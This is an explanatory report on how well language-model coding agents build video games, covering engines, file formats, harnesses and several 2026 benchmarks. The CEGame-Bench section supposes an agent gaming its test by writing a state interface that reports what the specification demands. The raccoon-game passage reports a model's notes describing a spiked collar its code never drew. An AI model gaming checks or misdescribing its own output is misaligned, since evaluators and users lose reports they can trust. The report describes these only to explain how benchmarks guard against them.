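# How well large language models can make video games: code, assets and levels

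## What does making a game require, and which parts can a language model write?

A video game is a program that redraws a picture many times a second and changes it in response to the player. Making one takes programming, drawing, animation, sound, level design and a lot of fiddly work to join these together. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, including program code. How much of a game it can write therefore depends on the file formats in which the game's parts are stored and on which other programs the model can operate.

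### A character touches a spike

In a platform game, a character runs and jumps between ledges. When it lands on a spike, the player expects the character to flinch, a sound to play, the health bar to shrink and, if no health is left, the game to restart. This requires seven parts to work together: the script containing the rule, the collision shapes, the picture, the animation, the sound, the health value and the restart. Godot, a free program for building games, shows how they fit together.

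The player sees a picture of the spike, but the program detects contact using an invisible outline called the collision shape. The two don't have to match, and if the outline is wider than the picture, the character gets hurt without visibly touching the spike. The spike only needs to detect contact, so it doesn't have to be solid. Godot's *Using Area2D* uses the example of a coin, which a developer builds as an "area", a region that detects when something enters it. A spike can be built the same way, with a script that hurts the character.

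The report travels as a signal, a message that an object emits when something happens to it. Godot's *Using signals* gives the example of a life bar that has to change when the player takes damage. Somebody must connect the signal to the right function, and developers get this wrong. In the Godot forum thread *Area2D not detecting CharacterBody2D*, one developer had connected the signal for areas, but the character was a "body", which has a separate signal, so the health value did not change and no sound played. In another thread, *Following a tutorial and having issues with 2D player/enemy collision*, the script was fine, but the collision settings made the object check for contacts on the wrong layer.

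A game also needs code for what happens after a collision. A beginner who follows Godot's *Coding the player* writes three lines that hide the character, emit a "hit" signal, and switch off the character's collision shape so that one collision does not count twice. A separate function for a new game moves the character back to the start, shows it and switches the shape on again. Without that last step, nothing could collide with the character, and in a platform game it would fall through the floor. Names must also match exactly, so an animation named "Walk" in the editor will not play if the script uses the name "walk".

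None of this is hard, but the information is spread across several places (a script, a scene, an image, a sound file and the project settings), and a mistake in one leaves the others looking correct.

### The game loop, the engine and the editor

A game runs on a repeating cycle that programmers call the game loop. On every frame, or picture the game draws, the script in Godot's tutorial checks which keys are down, moves the character and chooses the animation. Frames take varying amounts of time, so the script multiplies the character's speed by the time the last frame took. Otherwise the character would run faster on a faster computer. Physics runs at a separate rate, 60 steps a second by default, according to Godot's *Physics introduction*.

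Few developers write all this themselves. A game engine, such as Godot, Unity or Unreal Engine, supplies the loop, rendering, physics, input and an editor. Godot's overview of key concepts describes a game as a tree of nodes grouped into scenes. A node is one element, such as a picture or a collision shape, and a scene can be a character, a weapon, a menu or an entire level. An asset is any part of the game that is not code, such as a 3D model, texture, animation, sound or level file.

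*GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the editor, the graphical program where people lay out scenes and adjust animations, from the engine, which turns the result into a running game. It uses 333 small Godot tasks made from online tutorials, 82.4% of which involve images, fonts, shaders (small programs that control how surfaces look), audio or similar files. Learned simulators such as GameNGen, described in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), generate a game's video frame by frame in response to the player. They are a different technology, which this report does not cover.

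### Text files and binary files

A language model can write any part of a game that the engine stores as text. Browser games in JavaScript are the easiest case, because the rules, the menus and pictures made of simple shapes can sit in one file that any browser opens.

Godot comes close to that. Its scripts are text, and so are scenes in its TSCN format, which people can mostly read without special software. *Le Format de Fichier TSCN*, a partly translated page of Godot's manual, describes a scene containing a ball with a collision shape, a surface, a light and a camera in a couple of dozen lines. Changing the ball's colour means changing a few numbers. But the same page also shows a detailed 3D model in Godot's text format, with its 1,250 corner points stored as long rows of byte values. No one would write a character's face that way by hand, and there is little reason to have a language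 model do it.

Unity is a halfway case because it saves scenes and prefabs (templates for reusable objects) as YAML, a text format, but links files through opaque identifiers. Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unity Insight* that the C# code alone doesn't show even basic facts such as which prefabs use a given script. In one of their trials, two agents had to find the animation that a treasure chest depends on. The agent with ordinary search tools took 15 file operations and 176 seconds, while the one with an index of the links took three queries and 10.4 seconds. The size of the gap deserves some caution because Gu and colleagues built the index and picked the example, but the reason for it is clear enough. The chest is connected to its animation through two references that appear nowhere in the code.

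Unreal Engine saves its assets in binary .uasset files, which a text editor cannot usefully open. These assets include Blueprints, visual programs that developers build by joining boxes into a graph. Noland (2014), in *Diffing Unreal Assets*, wrote that ordinary tools for comparing two versions of a file also work poorly on this format, but that the editor could export text copies to compare. An agent can write Unreal's C++ code directly, but it needs the editor to build and save a Blueprint graph. Wu, Calderone and Tsen (2026), in *CraftBench-UE*, specified ten gameplay features in both C++ and Blueprint versions, and the models they tested completed the C++ versions more often.

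*From Code to Playable Systems* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that engines also differ in how many mistakes they catch before anyone plays. An agent can act on every mistake the engine reports, so any advantage models have with text-based engines may not come from the text format alone.

| Platform | Code | How it stores scenes | What it checks before play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | JavaScript | Usually in the code itself | Little beyond syntax |
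| Godot | GDScript | Text | Script parsing, scene loading |
| Unity | C# | YAML text plus imported assets | Compilation, references between files, scripted tests |
| Unreal Engine | C++ and Blueprint | Binary assets | Compilation, asset validation, scripted tests |

In Godot, a script that treats a number as text may not fail until the game reaches that line. A C# or C++ compiler rejects many such errors before the game runs. When Dong and colleagues had agents build the same game on two engines, the Unity or Unreal version usually scored higher than the one on a lighter engine.

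The storage format has also influenced which engine researchers use. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Godot partly because it is free and light, stores scenes as text and runs from the command line without a window. Other researchers chose it for similar reasons, and Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *UnityBench-Mini3D*, count far fewer tests on Unity or Unreal. There is therefore more evidence about Godot, which researchers picked because it is convenient for agents, and the findings may not carry over to the engines studios use for most large games.

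### Agents, harnesses and MCP

A language model cannot open a file or use the Unreal editor on its own. It needs a harness, a program such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode that gives the model tools. The model writes a request, for example to read a script or start the game, and the harness carries it out and returns the result, which may be the file's contents, an error message or a picture. A coding agent is a language model that uses a harness to read and edit files, run programs and act on the results until it judges its task done.

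The harness can change the outcome, so a test measures the model and harness together. Chi and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in both Google's harness and one called OpenHands, where it solved far fewer tasks. They attributed the difference to editing tools that did not suit the model. Zhou and colleagues ran some of their 21 models in more than one harness to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

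Agents increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for calling another program's functions, to work with programs that have graphical interfaces. Chi and colleagues wrote a very simple MCP server that opens a project in the Godot editor and returns a screenshot, so the model can see a scene it has so far only read as text. Engine makers now offer MCP tools that do much more. Unity has an official MCP server, and Unreal Engine 5.8 comes with an experimental MCP plugin. An agent can use such a connection to have the editor place an object or connect nodes in a Blueprint, without handling the binary file itself.

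Agents described as working "with MCP" can have different tools and permissions. Wu and colleagues compared two MCP tool sets for Unreal. One makes the agent look up editor operations in a catalogue and call them through a gateway, while the other lets the agent call them directly. For Blueprint tasks, the agents also had different permissions to edit files. A difference in results between the two tool sets therefore does not show which feature helped.

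### Where the pictures and sounds come from

An agent can make an asset by writing code that generates it. A few lines of JavaScript can draw a triangular spike, and a script for Blender, a free 3D modelling program, can build a castle out of blocks and cylinders. The model only has to write text, and the asset is easy to change later. But the model must describe shapes in numbers, often without seeing them.

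The agent can also call a separate AI system that generates images, 3D models or audio. The survey by Luo and colleagues includes DreamGarden, which turns an idea for a game into a plan and passes parts of it to specialist modules that produce assets and code. In this setup, the language model writes the request and another model makes the art, so the quality of the art is little evidence of the language model's ability. The generated files, especially 3D models, may also need repair before a game engine can use them well.

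The remaining route is to use ready-made assets from a library, as most tests of agents in engines do. Dong and colleagues put art and audio into each starting project, under licences that allow reuse, sometimes on condition of credit. In Sun, Li and colleagues' *JAMER* (2026), the model writes scenes and scripts but only describes each picture or sound needed, in a comment giving details such as size and style. The test then supplies a placeholder file. Chi and colleagues left out asset creation. High marks on such tests are evidence that a model can assemble a game, but they don't measure its ability to illustrate one. Even choosing from a library takes some visual understanding. Chi and colleagues often saw agents pick frames of a walking figure when the task called for an attack.

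### Six standards for a finished game

People say that a model "made a game" about very different results. It helps to keep six standards apart, in rising order.

1. It launches. The project opens and reaches a running state. Luo and colleagues, in *GameCraft-Bench*, give a project that fails here zero, whatever else it contains. Passing proves little: as Zhou and colleagues note, a project can compile and start with a character that sinks through the floor.
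2. It plays. A playable build starts, accepts input and has a working core activity, even if nobody can reach an ending. Dead controls, motionless enemies and spikes that do no harm come to light only when somebody, or some program, presses the keys.
3. It can be finished. A complete game lets the player start, reach an ending and restart, and, if it has saves, come back later and find everything as it was. Dong and colleagues test this by having a program play from the opening menu to the ending with real key presses, and by reopening the game to check what it saved.
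4. It matches its specification. The usual yardstick is a game design document, which sets out the rules, content, controls and goals. One of Dong and colleagues' documents says that a dash uses up one charge and that the game must refuse another dash for 0.4 seconds. Their program tries a second dash after 0.2 seconds, which should fail, and after 0.5, which should work.
5. People enjoy it. No list of rules settles this. Some researchers use a vision-language judge, a model that scores screenshots or video against written criteria, but it sees the game without having played it.
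6. It can be sold. A shippable game is a complete game with the content, stability, performance and legal clearance that a sale requires. An agent that fills a game with art of unknown origin may pass every test of play and still fail here.

The first three standards build on one another, since nobody can finish a game that does not start. The later standards are less strictly ordered, because following the whole design document is neither necessary nor sufficient for a game to be fun.

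## How good are browser games made from a single prompt?

A one-shot game is made from a single prompt, with no follow-up from a person. Many run in a web browser, where the whole project can be text, the game starts as soon as the page loads, and no game editor is needed.

*OpenGame* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets the browser partly for this reason. It uses Phaser, a library for 2D browser games, because a developer can write a complete Phaser game in plain JavaScript or its close relative TypeScript. The *VibeGame* team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran into a different problem when they connected a model to Unity. Unity offers many ways to do everything, and these change between versions, which made the model's results unreliable.

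For 3D, models often use Three.js, a JavaScript library that draws shapes, lights and shadows in the browser. In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the code for a guard dog from a game about thieving raccoons. The dog is crude, but the model built it entirely in code, without a modelling program or an imported file. Its body is a sphere stretched lengthwise, with smaller spheres for the head, snout, ears and eyes, and four short cylinders for legs. To make the dog walk, the code swings diagonal pairs of legs back and forth on a sine wave, which speeds up when the dog does. Claude's notes describe a spiked red collar, but the code draws a plain ring.

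The agent can also test its work immediately. It opens the page through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a browser, then presses keys and takes screenshots. In Willison's August test, Claude found that the raccoon was invisible on narrow phone screens and that the star rating on the victory screen was blocking taps on the button for the next night. It fixed both faults before it finished. Such checks can miss obvious faults. When Willison (2026) gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, each raccoon had a giant eyeball floating over its head, although the agent had looked at screenshots while working.

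That game took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at OpenAI's normal prices. *Vibecode Benchmarks* (Rašić, 2026) also lists times and costs, in a public collection of a few browser games that visitors can play in versions built by many different models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 took 46 to 48 minutes and cost $11 to $14 for each of three games: a strategy game, a flight simulator and a block-building game like Minecraft. In July, Opus 5 took 40 to 90 minutes and cost $19 to $24 for each of the same three. Rašić gives no scores, and he marks a few entries where he had to step in, such as a strategy game by Sonnet 5 in which he reported one bug.

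### Games that work and games that follow the brief

In April 2026, Jiang and colleagues described three ways in which general-purpose models failed at making whole games. Some models lost track of the game's overall state, so the game froze or never ended. Others ignored the library's physics and scene systems and wrote their own. Models also produced files that looked fine separately but did not fit together, for example when the code used an image name that was not in the asset list. To avoid these faults, the researchers built an agent that starts from a ready-made project skeleton and keeps a growing record of errors and the fixes that worked. They tested it on 150 prompts. A program ran each game, and a vision-language judge assessed it.

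A month later, *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents got a whole browser game right. Its specifications for 111 games state how each game starts, what the controls do, how the score changes, when the game ends and how to restart it. Twelve agents, in 14 configurations, had one attempt at each game. Another agent, GPT-5.4 running in Codex, then opened the result in Chrome, played it for up to two hours and chose one of three labels. "Excellent" means the game met its main requirements fully and stably. "Usable" means a player could get through the main part despite faults elsewhere. "Unusable" means the core of the game did not work or the page did not open.

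The best configuration produced a game that was at least usable 76.9% of the time and an excellent one 20.2% of the time. Nearly a quarter of its games had no working core, and more than half worked but had faults. You et al. had found almost the same split in an earlier pilot with Claude Opus 4.6, where 77.9% of the games were at least usable and 21.5% were excellent. By the spring of 2026, a good agent could usually make a browser game that someone could play, but it seldom made one that did everything in the specification.

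### GameGen: 97 games from an empty folder

*GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in August. The suite also covers repair and later improvement, but its GameGen track tests only the first build. For each game, a model received a written brief and an empty folder, with no template, pictures, sounds or prescribed engine, and had one session to produce a browser game. All 15 models attempted all 97 briefs, which spanned 11 genres and included 44 for 3D games.

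Each game received four marks out of 100, and the overall score is their plain average. Completeness covers the core events on a checklist for that game, and richness covers bonus events, such as extra mechanics or more varied levels. An agent marked completeness and richness by finding the relevant code and then playing the game, and it gave credit only for what worked in play. People judged visual quality and player experience, which includes how the controls respond and how the game feels from moment to moment.

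| Model | Overall | Completeness | Richness | Player experience | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.7 | 94.4 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 80.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.8 | 89.2 | 62.8 | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.3 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.9 | 84.4 | 49.6 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4 | 79.6 | 42.0 | 63.2 | 68.8 |
| Mean of all 15 models | 63.3 | 77.5 | 46.1 | 61.5 | 68.2 |

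Every model scored lower on richness than on completeness. Models built the basic game first and often added little to it. Richness is improving quickly, with Anthropic's Opus 5 scoring 22.4 points higher on it than Opus 4.8, but the score for player experience, given by people who played the games, rose by only 0.4.

All 15 models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. This may have helped the Claude models, so the gap between them and GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhat uncertain.

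The 3D games averaged 60.1, against 65.9 for the 2D games, and Kimi K3 was the only model that scored higher in 3D. Completeness fell by 8.8 points, but visual quality fell by only 2.4. The missing parts were more often rules or actions than visuals, so a screenshot of a 3D game would show little of what had gone wrong. The 2D and 3D games had different briefs, so some of the drop may be due to differences between the games other than the third dimension.

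Chen and colleagues also looked for menus, labels and buttons that covered one another or ran off the screen. They found signs of this in 221 of 1,455 runs, or 15.2%. The rate was 7.2% for Fable 5, 10.3% for Opus 5 and 22.7% for Seed-2.1-pro, the weakest model overall. These figures are rough because the team searched the evaluation reports for words such as "overlap" and "off-screen". This can count reports in which the evaluator mentioned overlap only to rule it out, and it misses faults described in other words.

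Another common fault was a feature that existed in the code but did not work properly in play. This happened in 5.32% of about 43,000 checks, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 0.4% for Fable 5, 0.9% for Opus 5 and 17.3% for Seed-2.1-pro. By August, this kind of fault had almost disappeared from the two leading models' games. Loading failures and crashes caused 56% of the cases. In another 16% the game moved into the wrong state, and in most of the rest the player got no visible response or an unclear one. A single crash can disable many features at once, so the 56% may come from a small number of broken games.

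### AAAWorld: comparison with games on sale

In *AAAWorld*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the models' games with commercial ones. "AAA" is the industry's term for games with very large budgets, though most of the comparison games are smaller. They collected 1,001 games released from 2016 to 2025 and sold on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and based their main study on 135 of them. They prompted the models to make a high-quality, original game in Three.js that borrowed only the core mechanics of a named game, with new names, characters, art, sound and code.

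In the "play before judge" method, a playtester first read a description of the commercial game and watched a video of it. The playtester then played the generated game, without knowing which model or harness had made it, while the system recorded the screen and the keys pressed. After playing, the playtester gave the game a rating called Reference Attainment, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. A rating below 50 means the game is clearly worse than similar games. A rating from 50 to 74 means it has a recognisable, playable core but clear gaps, and 75 or above means it comes close to the commercial game within the limits of one scene. A game that failed to start scored zero.

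Of more than 1,000 volunteers, 63 passed the selection and took part. They gave 11,794 valid ratings to 979 playable builds, at least ten per build, so no score depends on one person's taste alone.

The team had Gemini 3.7 Flash build every game once, then sorted most tasks into Easy, Medium and Hard tiers by how those builds scored on automatic checks. All eight models in the main comparison attempted the Easy tasks, but only the best four went on to Medium and the best two to Hard. The team later added three newer models for a separate set of 15 Challenge tasks. The table gives mean Reference Attainment for first builds in the OpenCode harness.

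| Model | Easy (30 tasks) | Medium (40) | Hard (50) | Challenge (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | 45.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.6 | 48.2 | 42.7 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | – | 38.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.5 | 37.6 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.2 | 35.2 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 28.5 | – | – | – |
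| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.9 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 24.5 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13.7 | – | – | – |

These results don't clearly show which model is best. GPT-6 Astra led all three tiers, with scores from 42.7 to 48.2, but its lead over Opus 5.5 on the Hard tasks could be due to chance. On the Challenge tasks, Opus 5.5 beat it in 11 of 15 games. Fable 5.2 had the highest Challenge score, 48.07, but its margin of error overlaps with those of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores also varied with the harness. On the same 15 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.9 in OpenCode and 32.0 in a harness called Prime.

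A much clearer result is that no model averaged 50 on any set of tasks. The playtesters also graded stability, playability, visual quality and feedback to the player. On the Easy tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged close to a B, the middle of five grades, for both playability and visual quality. A B for playability means that the main game works but the controls have clear shortcomings, and a B for visual quality means that the scene is recognisable but plainly simplified. Of the four qualities, playability was most closely related to the overall rating, so good visuals seldom made up for poor playability.

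Some faults were basic. In a racing game based on *Need for Speed Unbound*, the left and right keys were reversed. The games also differed in design. For a task based on *Planet Zoo*, players preferred Opus 5.5's game, which gave them an open plot, a path and some building tools, to GPT-6 Astra's, which opened on a zoo that already had animals and a management panel.

### What a player learns in 73 seconds

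Half the play sessions in *AAAWorld* lasted 73 seconds or less, so the ratings are better evidence about a game's opening than about the whole game. In that time, a player can discover reversed steering, an awkward camera or a dull first fight, but can't learn whether a strategy game stays interesting, whether the difficulty rises sensibly or whether there is a second level worth reaching.

Short sessions could have pushed the scores either way. They could have helped games with only a minute of content, because players left before running out of things to do, and hurt games that start slowly and improve later. Players who stayed longer gave slightly higher ratings, but the connection was weak, and people may have stayed longer because they liked the game.

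The builds were also small. Each was a scene with the core mechanics of a commercial game, and the top band of the scale requires closeness to that game only "within scene scope". Most of the game lay outside the task, so a score of 48 does not mean that a model had made 48% of it.

This probably explains why games based on big-budget titles did almost as well as the rest. Over all 135 tasks they averaged 38.4, against 38.9 for the others. That comparison makes them look better than they were, because they made up 27 of the 50 Hard tasks, which only the two strongest models of the main study attempted, but only 11 of the 70 Easy and Medium tasks, where weaker models pulled the averages down. When the team compared scores within the same model and tier, games based on big-budget titles scored 3.3 points lower. Even that is a small difference, considering how much more the original titles cost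 to make. Much of that money goes into the amount of content, and a playtester who sees one scene for a minute can't tell that the rest is missing.

### Why the same model scores 80 in one test and 35 in the other

Claude Opus 5 scored 79.7 on GameGen, but 29.2 on AAAWorld's Easy tasks and 35.2 on its Medium ones. The scores seem to differ mainly because the two teams compared its games with different things.

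Chen and colleagues drew up their checklists after all 15 models had finished. For each brief, an agent listed the events in the 15 versions of the game, merged duplicates, and sorted the list into core and bonus events. People then edited the list, partly based on how many models had included each event. If none of the 15 models made karts skid on wet roads in a racing game, for example, that event would be unlikely to reach the checklist, so the models would probably not lose marks for leaving it out.

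Opus 5's completeness score of 94.4 therefore means that it built nearly all of the core features found across 15 models' attempts at the same game. The briefs named the required features, so the checklists were not arbitrary, and pooling the events is a sensible way to rank models against one another. But the method is a poor measure of how far the whole group is from professional work, because a weakness that every model shares hardly affects the scores.

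AAAWorld's playtesters had just watched a video of a professionally made game. They could lower a rating for anything that game had and the model's lacked, such as convincing animation or satisfying hits, even if no model had ever managed it.

The other differences between the tests look too small to explain a gap of more than 40 points. More than half of GameGen's briefs were for 2D games, while AAAWorld used 3D scenes and "2.5D" ones, which lie between flat and fully 3D. But GameGen's 3D games scored only about six points lower than its 2D ones. AAAWorld gave zero to builds that failed to start, and Opus 5 had seven of those on the Easy tasks, but the 23 that did start still averaged only about 38. The automatic half of GameGen's score can't be the whole explanation either, since the people who judged Opus 5's games gave them 72.4 for experience and 80.4 for looks. Running the same builds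 through both tests would settle the matter, but nobody has done so. The closest available comparison is within AAAWorld, where a checklist of working functions averaged about 85 on builds that players rated at about 40.

The four models that took part in both tests finished in the same order on AAAWorld's Easy tasks as in GameGen: Opus 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4-Flash. GameGen is the better guide to whether a model will build the features in a brief, while AAAWorld is better for judging how the result would look next to a commercial game.

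### Four games that one programmer enjoyed

In August 2026, Willison thought the raccoon game was impressive for a single prompt but mediocre as a game. It had working guards, a dog that followed scent, and music that the code generated as it ran. But it was very easy, and a player who had collected everything in the yard could only wait for dawn. He had made quite a few games by prompting alone and found them all deeply disappointing to play. He concluded that designing a fun game was still a human ability.

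By 28 October Willison had changed his mind. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes four browser games that he made in the preceding weeks without looking at the code and "genuinely enjoyed playing". He gave most of the credit to Claude Opus 5.5, which he found better than earlier models at 3D modelling, music and, above all, game design.

The smallest of the four, Tree Appreciator, is a true one-shot game. In a two-sentence prompt, he asked for a Three.js game with that title in which the player sees two algorithmically generated trees and appreciates their differences, and he told Claude to think hard about how to make it "both fun and beautiful". He typed this into the ordinary Claude app on his phone, and Opus 5.5, on its Max setting, worked for three hours and seven minutes.

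It returned a spot-the-difference game. The player can rotate two trees in the same landscape, zoom in and tap any differences, such as a red mushroom at the foot of one trunk or a patch of green among red leaves. The game has music, hints and a score, and finished trees go into a collection called a herbarium. According to the opening message, both trees grew from one seed. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so the same seed produces the same tree, and the code then only has to change a few details.

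The idea suits a language model unusually well because code can draw as many trees as the game needs, so nobody has to supply artwork. The game also needs no enemies, story or hand-designed levels. Willison's prompt contained the central idea, and Claude worked out the rest, including the herbarium, which Willison singled out for the cosy sense of accomplishment it gave him.

At least two of the other three games took more than one prompt. Emberwick began as a fantasy village in which walls turn transparent when the player walks indoors. Willison then asked for hills, basements with a tunnel between them, and a cave with a sleeping troll. Battle Drones, a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer*, went through 12 major versions and 321 saved sets of changes, according to *Battle Drones* (Willison, 2026). The first version, made by Fable 5 in July, was no fun to play. The third, made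 by Opus 5.5 in October, had much better graphics but still bored him quickly. He then told Claude to "Make it a LOT more fun", and by his account the next version was. Both games are evidence of what a person and a model can make together over many rounds, rather than what a single prompt produces.

### How much weight one person's experience can bear

Willison's account shows that Opus 5.5 can turn one prompt into a small game that an adult enjoys, and readers can play Tree Appreciator to judge for themselves. We can't tell from his account how often this happens, because he chose which games to write about and doesn't say how many prompts failed.

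Willison was also playing games based on his own ideas. People tend to like a game more when they thought of it, and a programmer who has tried many such prompts knows what to ask for. AAAWorld's playtesters, by contrast, were playing a stranger's version of a commercial game and had just seen the original. There is no famous game about appreciating trees to compare with Willison's, which may be one reason he liked it so much. The low scores in AAAWorld and his enthusiasm can both be right, because a small, original game can be good even if it falls far short of *Need for Speed*.

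His praise is more persuasive because he had changed his mind. Working in much the same way, he had reported disappointment in August and again in the early stages of Battle Drones, and he had expected to stay disappointed. The most likely cause of the change is a new model that came out in between. By October he was also asking for fun more directly, but the August prompt had asked for a fun game too, so the wording cannot explain everything.

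Willison also thought that GPT-6 Astra could certainly build a game but was not as good as Opus 5.5 at making one fun, though he said he had not studied this exhaustively. *AAAWorld* has no grade for fun, but it does grade playability, which covers the controls and the core of the game. Those results partly fit his impression. Opus 5.5 scored 9.7 out of 25 on the Challenge tasks, against 7.9 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the Easy and Medium tasks, and the two were nearly level on the Hard ones.

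He expected OpenAI to catch up by the end of the year. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on 11 of the 15 Challenge tasks. Its games scored 9.1 for visual quality, compared with 7.2 for those of Opus 5.5, but playtesters gave them only 8.1 for playability.

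## Can agents build a complete game in a professional engine?

CEGame-Bench (Dong et al., October 2026) tests whether an agent can go beyond browser games and, without help, make a complete game with a reachable ending and working saves. The benchmark covers five engines.

The test has 50 games, ten each for Godot, Unity, Unreal, Roblox Studio (the editor for games on the Roblox platform) and Defold (a light engine whose games are mostly Lua scripts). The games range from puzzles to 3D combat. Thirty-three are versions of open-source games, with new names and numbers so that an agent gains little from having seen the originals in training. The other 17 are new designs.

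### An empty project, a design document and one hour

For each game, the agent gets a starter project that opens but contains none of the game, along with art, sound, a manual for the engine's tools and a 15-section design document. The prompt specifies a full game, not a prototype, and a one-hour limit that includes compile time. Nobody answers questions or tests the game while the agent works. The agent can organise the code as it likes. In Unreal, it can use Blueprints or only C++, though Wu and colleagues found agents more reliable with C++.

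This freedom makes the games hard to test. Two agents may give the player's character different names, build the levels differently and make everything move at a different speed, so a testing program has no fixed place to find the information it needs. Dong and colleagues solved this by requiring every game to include a state interface, a small set of functions that the testing program can call. One function reports named facts, such as the player's position or the number of dashes left. Another loads a particular point in the game, such as the start of a later level, and a third restarts the game. None of them can act for the player, so to test a dash, the program sends a press of the Shift key through the engine's input system. It then checks that the number of dashes has fallen by exactly one and that the meter on the screen shows the new number.

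An agent could try to cheat by writing an interface that reports whatever the design document requires, so the program compares the reports with screenshots, logs or other values, and tries actions that the game shouldn't allow. An agent could also make a good game but get the interface wrong, and the game would then fail every check that relies on the interface. Such mistakes can't explain most of the low scores, because the interface responded correctly to a first request in 94% of the projects.

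Each game has about 47 checks, which fall into six dimensions.

| Dimension | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 10 | The project imports, compiles and opens its first scene |
| Completeness | 30 | The required characters, levels, menus and content exist |
| Mechanics | 20 | Actions, rules, collisions and enemies work as specified |
| Lifecycle | 20 | Level changes, endings, restarts and saves work |
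| Feedback | 10 | The display, sounds and animations respond to the player |
| Presentation | 10 | The game looks as good as a reference version |

The program scores the first five, worth 90 points in total, by running the game. A vision-language judge scores presentation, worth the other 10, from screenshots.

The program can load later points directly, so one fault doesn't ruin the whole score. If the door between two levels is stuck, the program can still load and test the second level. It can't skip ahead in the player journey, the full playthrough from menu to ending, which takes 39 steps on average and 76 in the hard games. The program steers by the character's current position, so it can follow the same route in versions that run at different speeds. Dong and colleagues count a game as solved only if the journey succeeds, the saved state survives a restart and a reopening, and every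 critical check passes.

### Most projects open, but few games can be finished

Dong and colleagues ran seven combinations of model and harness three times on each game, for 1,050 runs in all. Integration scores averaged between 8.9 and 9.7 out of 10 on every engine, so the agents could usually deliver a project that compiled and opened. But the player journey reached the ending in only 16% of runs, and 4% produced a solved game.

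The table gives the mean score out of 90, without the judge's marks for presentation.

| Model and harness | Defold | Godot | Roblox Studio | Unity | Unreal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 62.7 | 49.8 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5 | 21.5 | 38.6 | 63.6 | 28.8 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 48.8 | 21.4 | 35.5 | 60.5 | 25.1 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek Harness | 41.6 | 35.4 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
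| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 25.8 | 34.2 | 48.9 | 47.5 | 18.9 | 35.1 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 5.8 | 14.5 | 23.6 | 55.7 | 34.5 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 33.2 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 41.1 | 20.0 | 25.8 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 65.0 points, far ahead of the runner-up's 41.0. That is 72% of the available points, not the share of its games that work. A game can pass most of its checks at points the program loads directly, even if one broken level change makes the ending unreachable. The 16% covers all seven combinations, so GPT-6 Astra probably finished more than 16% of its games.

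A person might also finish some games in which the program got stuck, but this probably matters little. The program completed every reference game that engineers built, and when other engineers rebuilt each game with a deliberately different structure, the scores differed by at most 2.5 points.

The ranking of the other models depends heavily on the engine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex came second of seven on Roblox Studio and last on Unreal. Moving it to DeepSeek's own harness raised its Unreal score by 19.8 points and lowered its Roblox score by 21.9. A ranking from Godot alone, the engine most researchers use, is therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would do in Unreal.

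### From missing content to broken restarts

Weak and strong agents tend to fail in different ways. Dong and colleagues divided the 35 engine scores in the table into thirds and looked for the weakest part of the games in each. In the lowest third, it was most often completeness, with agents earning only 12% of the points for required content. In the middle third, it was mechanics, where the content was present but the rules broke during play. In the top third, it was lifecycle, which covers restarts, saves and moving between levels.

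Three of the games illustrate this. In *Captain 2D Platformer*, built in Unreal, the health and key counters started at the right values, but the agent had placed the character, enemies and springs below the room, so no player could reach the goal. The game scored 15.2 out of 100. *RollBall*, also in Unreal, scored 57.2. Its traps and restart worked, but the holes on the screen were in different places from the traps, so a ball could set off a trap while on floor that looked safe. *Relay Foundry*, in Roblox Studio, scored 95.7. Players could complete all three factory orders, but the game lost points for its restart and for buttons that covered signs in the game world.

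The differences within each third are sometimes small. In the top third, agents earned 56% of the lifecycle points and 61% of the points in both mechanics and feedback, so even the better games had many problems with their rules. Restarts and saves may also be difficult whatever the engine, because each new feature adds something that the restart has to reset and the save file has to store. An agent that tests only the feature itself won't notice a missing reset or save.

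### The same game on two engines

Unity had the highest average in the main study and Godot the lowest, but each engine had its own ten games, so the averages can't show which engine is easier. To find out, Dong and colleagues had agents build the same games on two engines. Each comparison paired Unity or Unreal with one of the three lighter engines and used ten games, the five hardest from each engine's set. Each game kept the same design document on both engines, and no code was carried over.

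| Lead over the lighter engine, in points out of 90 | Defold | Godot | Roblox Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | +11.6 | +10.4 | −4.3 |
| Unreal Engine | +21.2 | +21.5 | +8.5 |

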